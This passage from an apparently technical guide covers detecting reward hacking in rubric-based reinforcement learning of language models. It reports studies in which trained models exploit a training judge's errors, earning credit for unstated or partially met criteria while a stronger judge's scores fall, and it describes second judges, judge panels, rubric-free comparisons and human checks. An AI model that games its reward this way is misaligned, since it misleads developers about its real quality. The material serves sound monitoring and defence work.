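B's leak is hard to detect from the average privacy score of −1.2. Resolution is the worst dimension, with a third of the responses below the floor. Comparing these shares makes more sense than comparing rescaled averages, because the developer has decided what is unacceptable on each dimension. Half the responses fail on at least one dimension, including the two with the highest rewards. Failures among the top-scoring responses are worth reporting separately, because training encourages those responses.

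If the share of responses scoring below a dimension's floor rises, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and add a gate or a constraint on that dimension. Detecting rare failures takes large samples, because even when 300 independent responses contain no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence.

### A second judge

All of these figures depend on the judge that also supplies the reward, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, scored the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical questions.

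Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

A widening gap between the two curves is the warning sign. The size of the gap is weaker evidence, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness would shift a whole curve up or down, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues also track the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. It averaged 40% over the last 200 steps on the medical questions.

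Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response in a group. This raised the 8B model's average score from the stronger judge over the last 200 steps by 1 to 2 points on medicine and 6 to 7 on science. The peak scores changed much less, so keeping the checkpoint from the peak would give most of the benefit without dropping any criteria. A developer who drops criteria should exempt the critical ones, or leaks won't affect the reward at some training steps.

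Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three strong judges from different companies. They measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge since the last check, 25 steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

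In about a third of the rejected criteria, the judge had given credit when the response met only some of several requirements, so splitting such criteria should help. In another third, it had given credit for something the response never stated. In most of the rest, the response covered the right topic but made a different claim. A stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

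Developers can also test their monitoring. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment whose judge has known biases, so they can tell when the model starts to exploit those biases. They also explored using an AI agent to find that point from the training logs.

### Judging without the rubric

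A second judge that uses the same rubric can't reveal a missing dimension. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The developer should therefore ask some judges which of two responses is better overall, and why, without showing them the criteria. If they repeatedly mention something the rubric omits, the rubric probably needs a new dimension.

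People who don't know which model wrote which response should make some of these comparisons. The three-judge panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with each other, but language models can share biases that people don't have.

Human checks are often too small. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, comparing 28 conversations from each of two models, as *Sotopia-RL* did, gives a standard error of about 0.53 points for the difference in mean scores. A real improvement of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 800 conversations per model. With a smaller budget, people can read a random sample to estimate overall quality, plus the responses on which the judges disagree most, where training is more likely to have exploited scoring mistakes.
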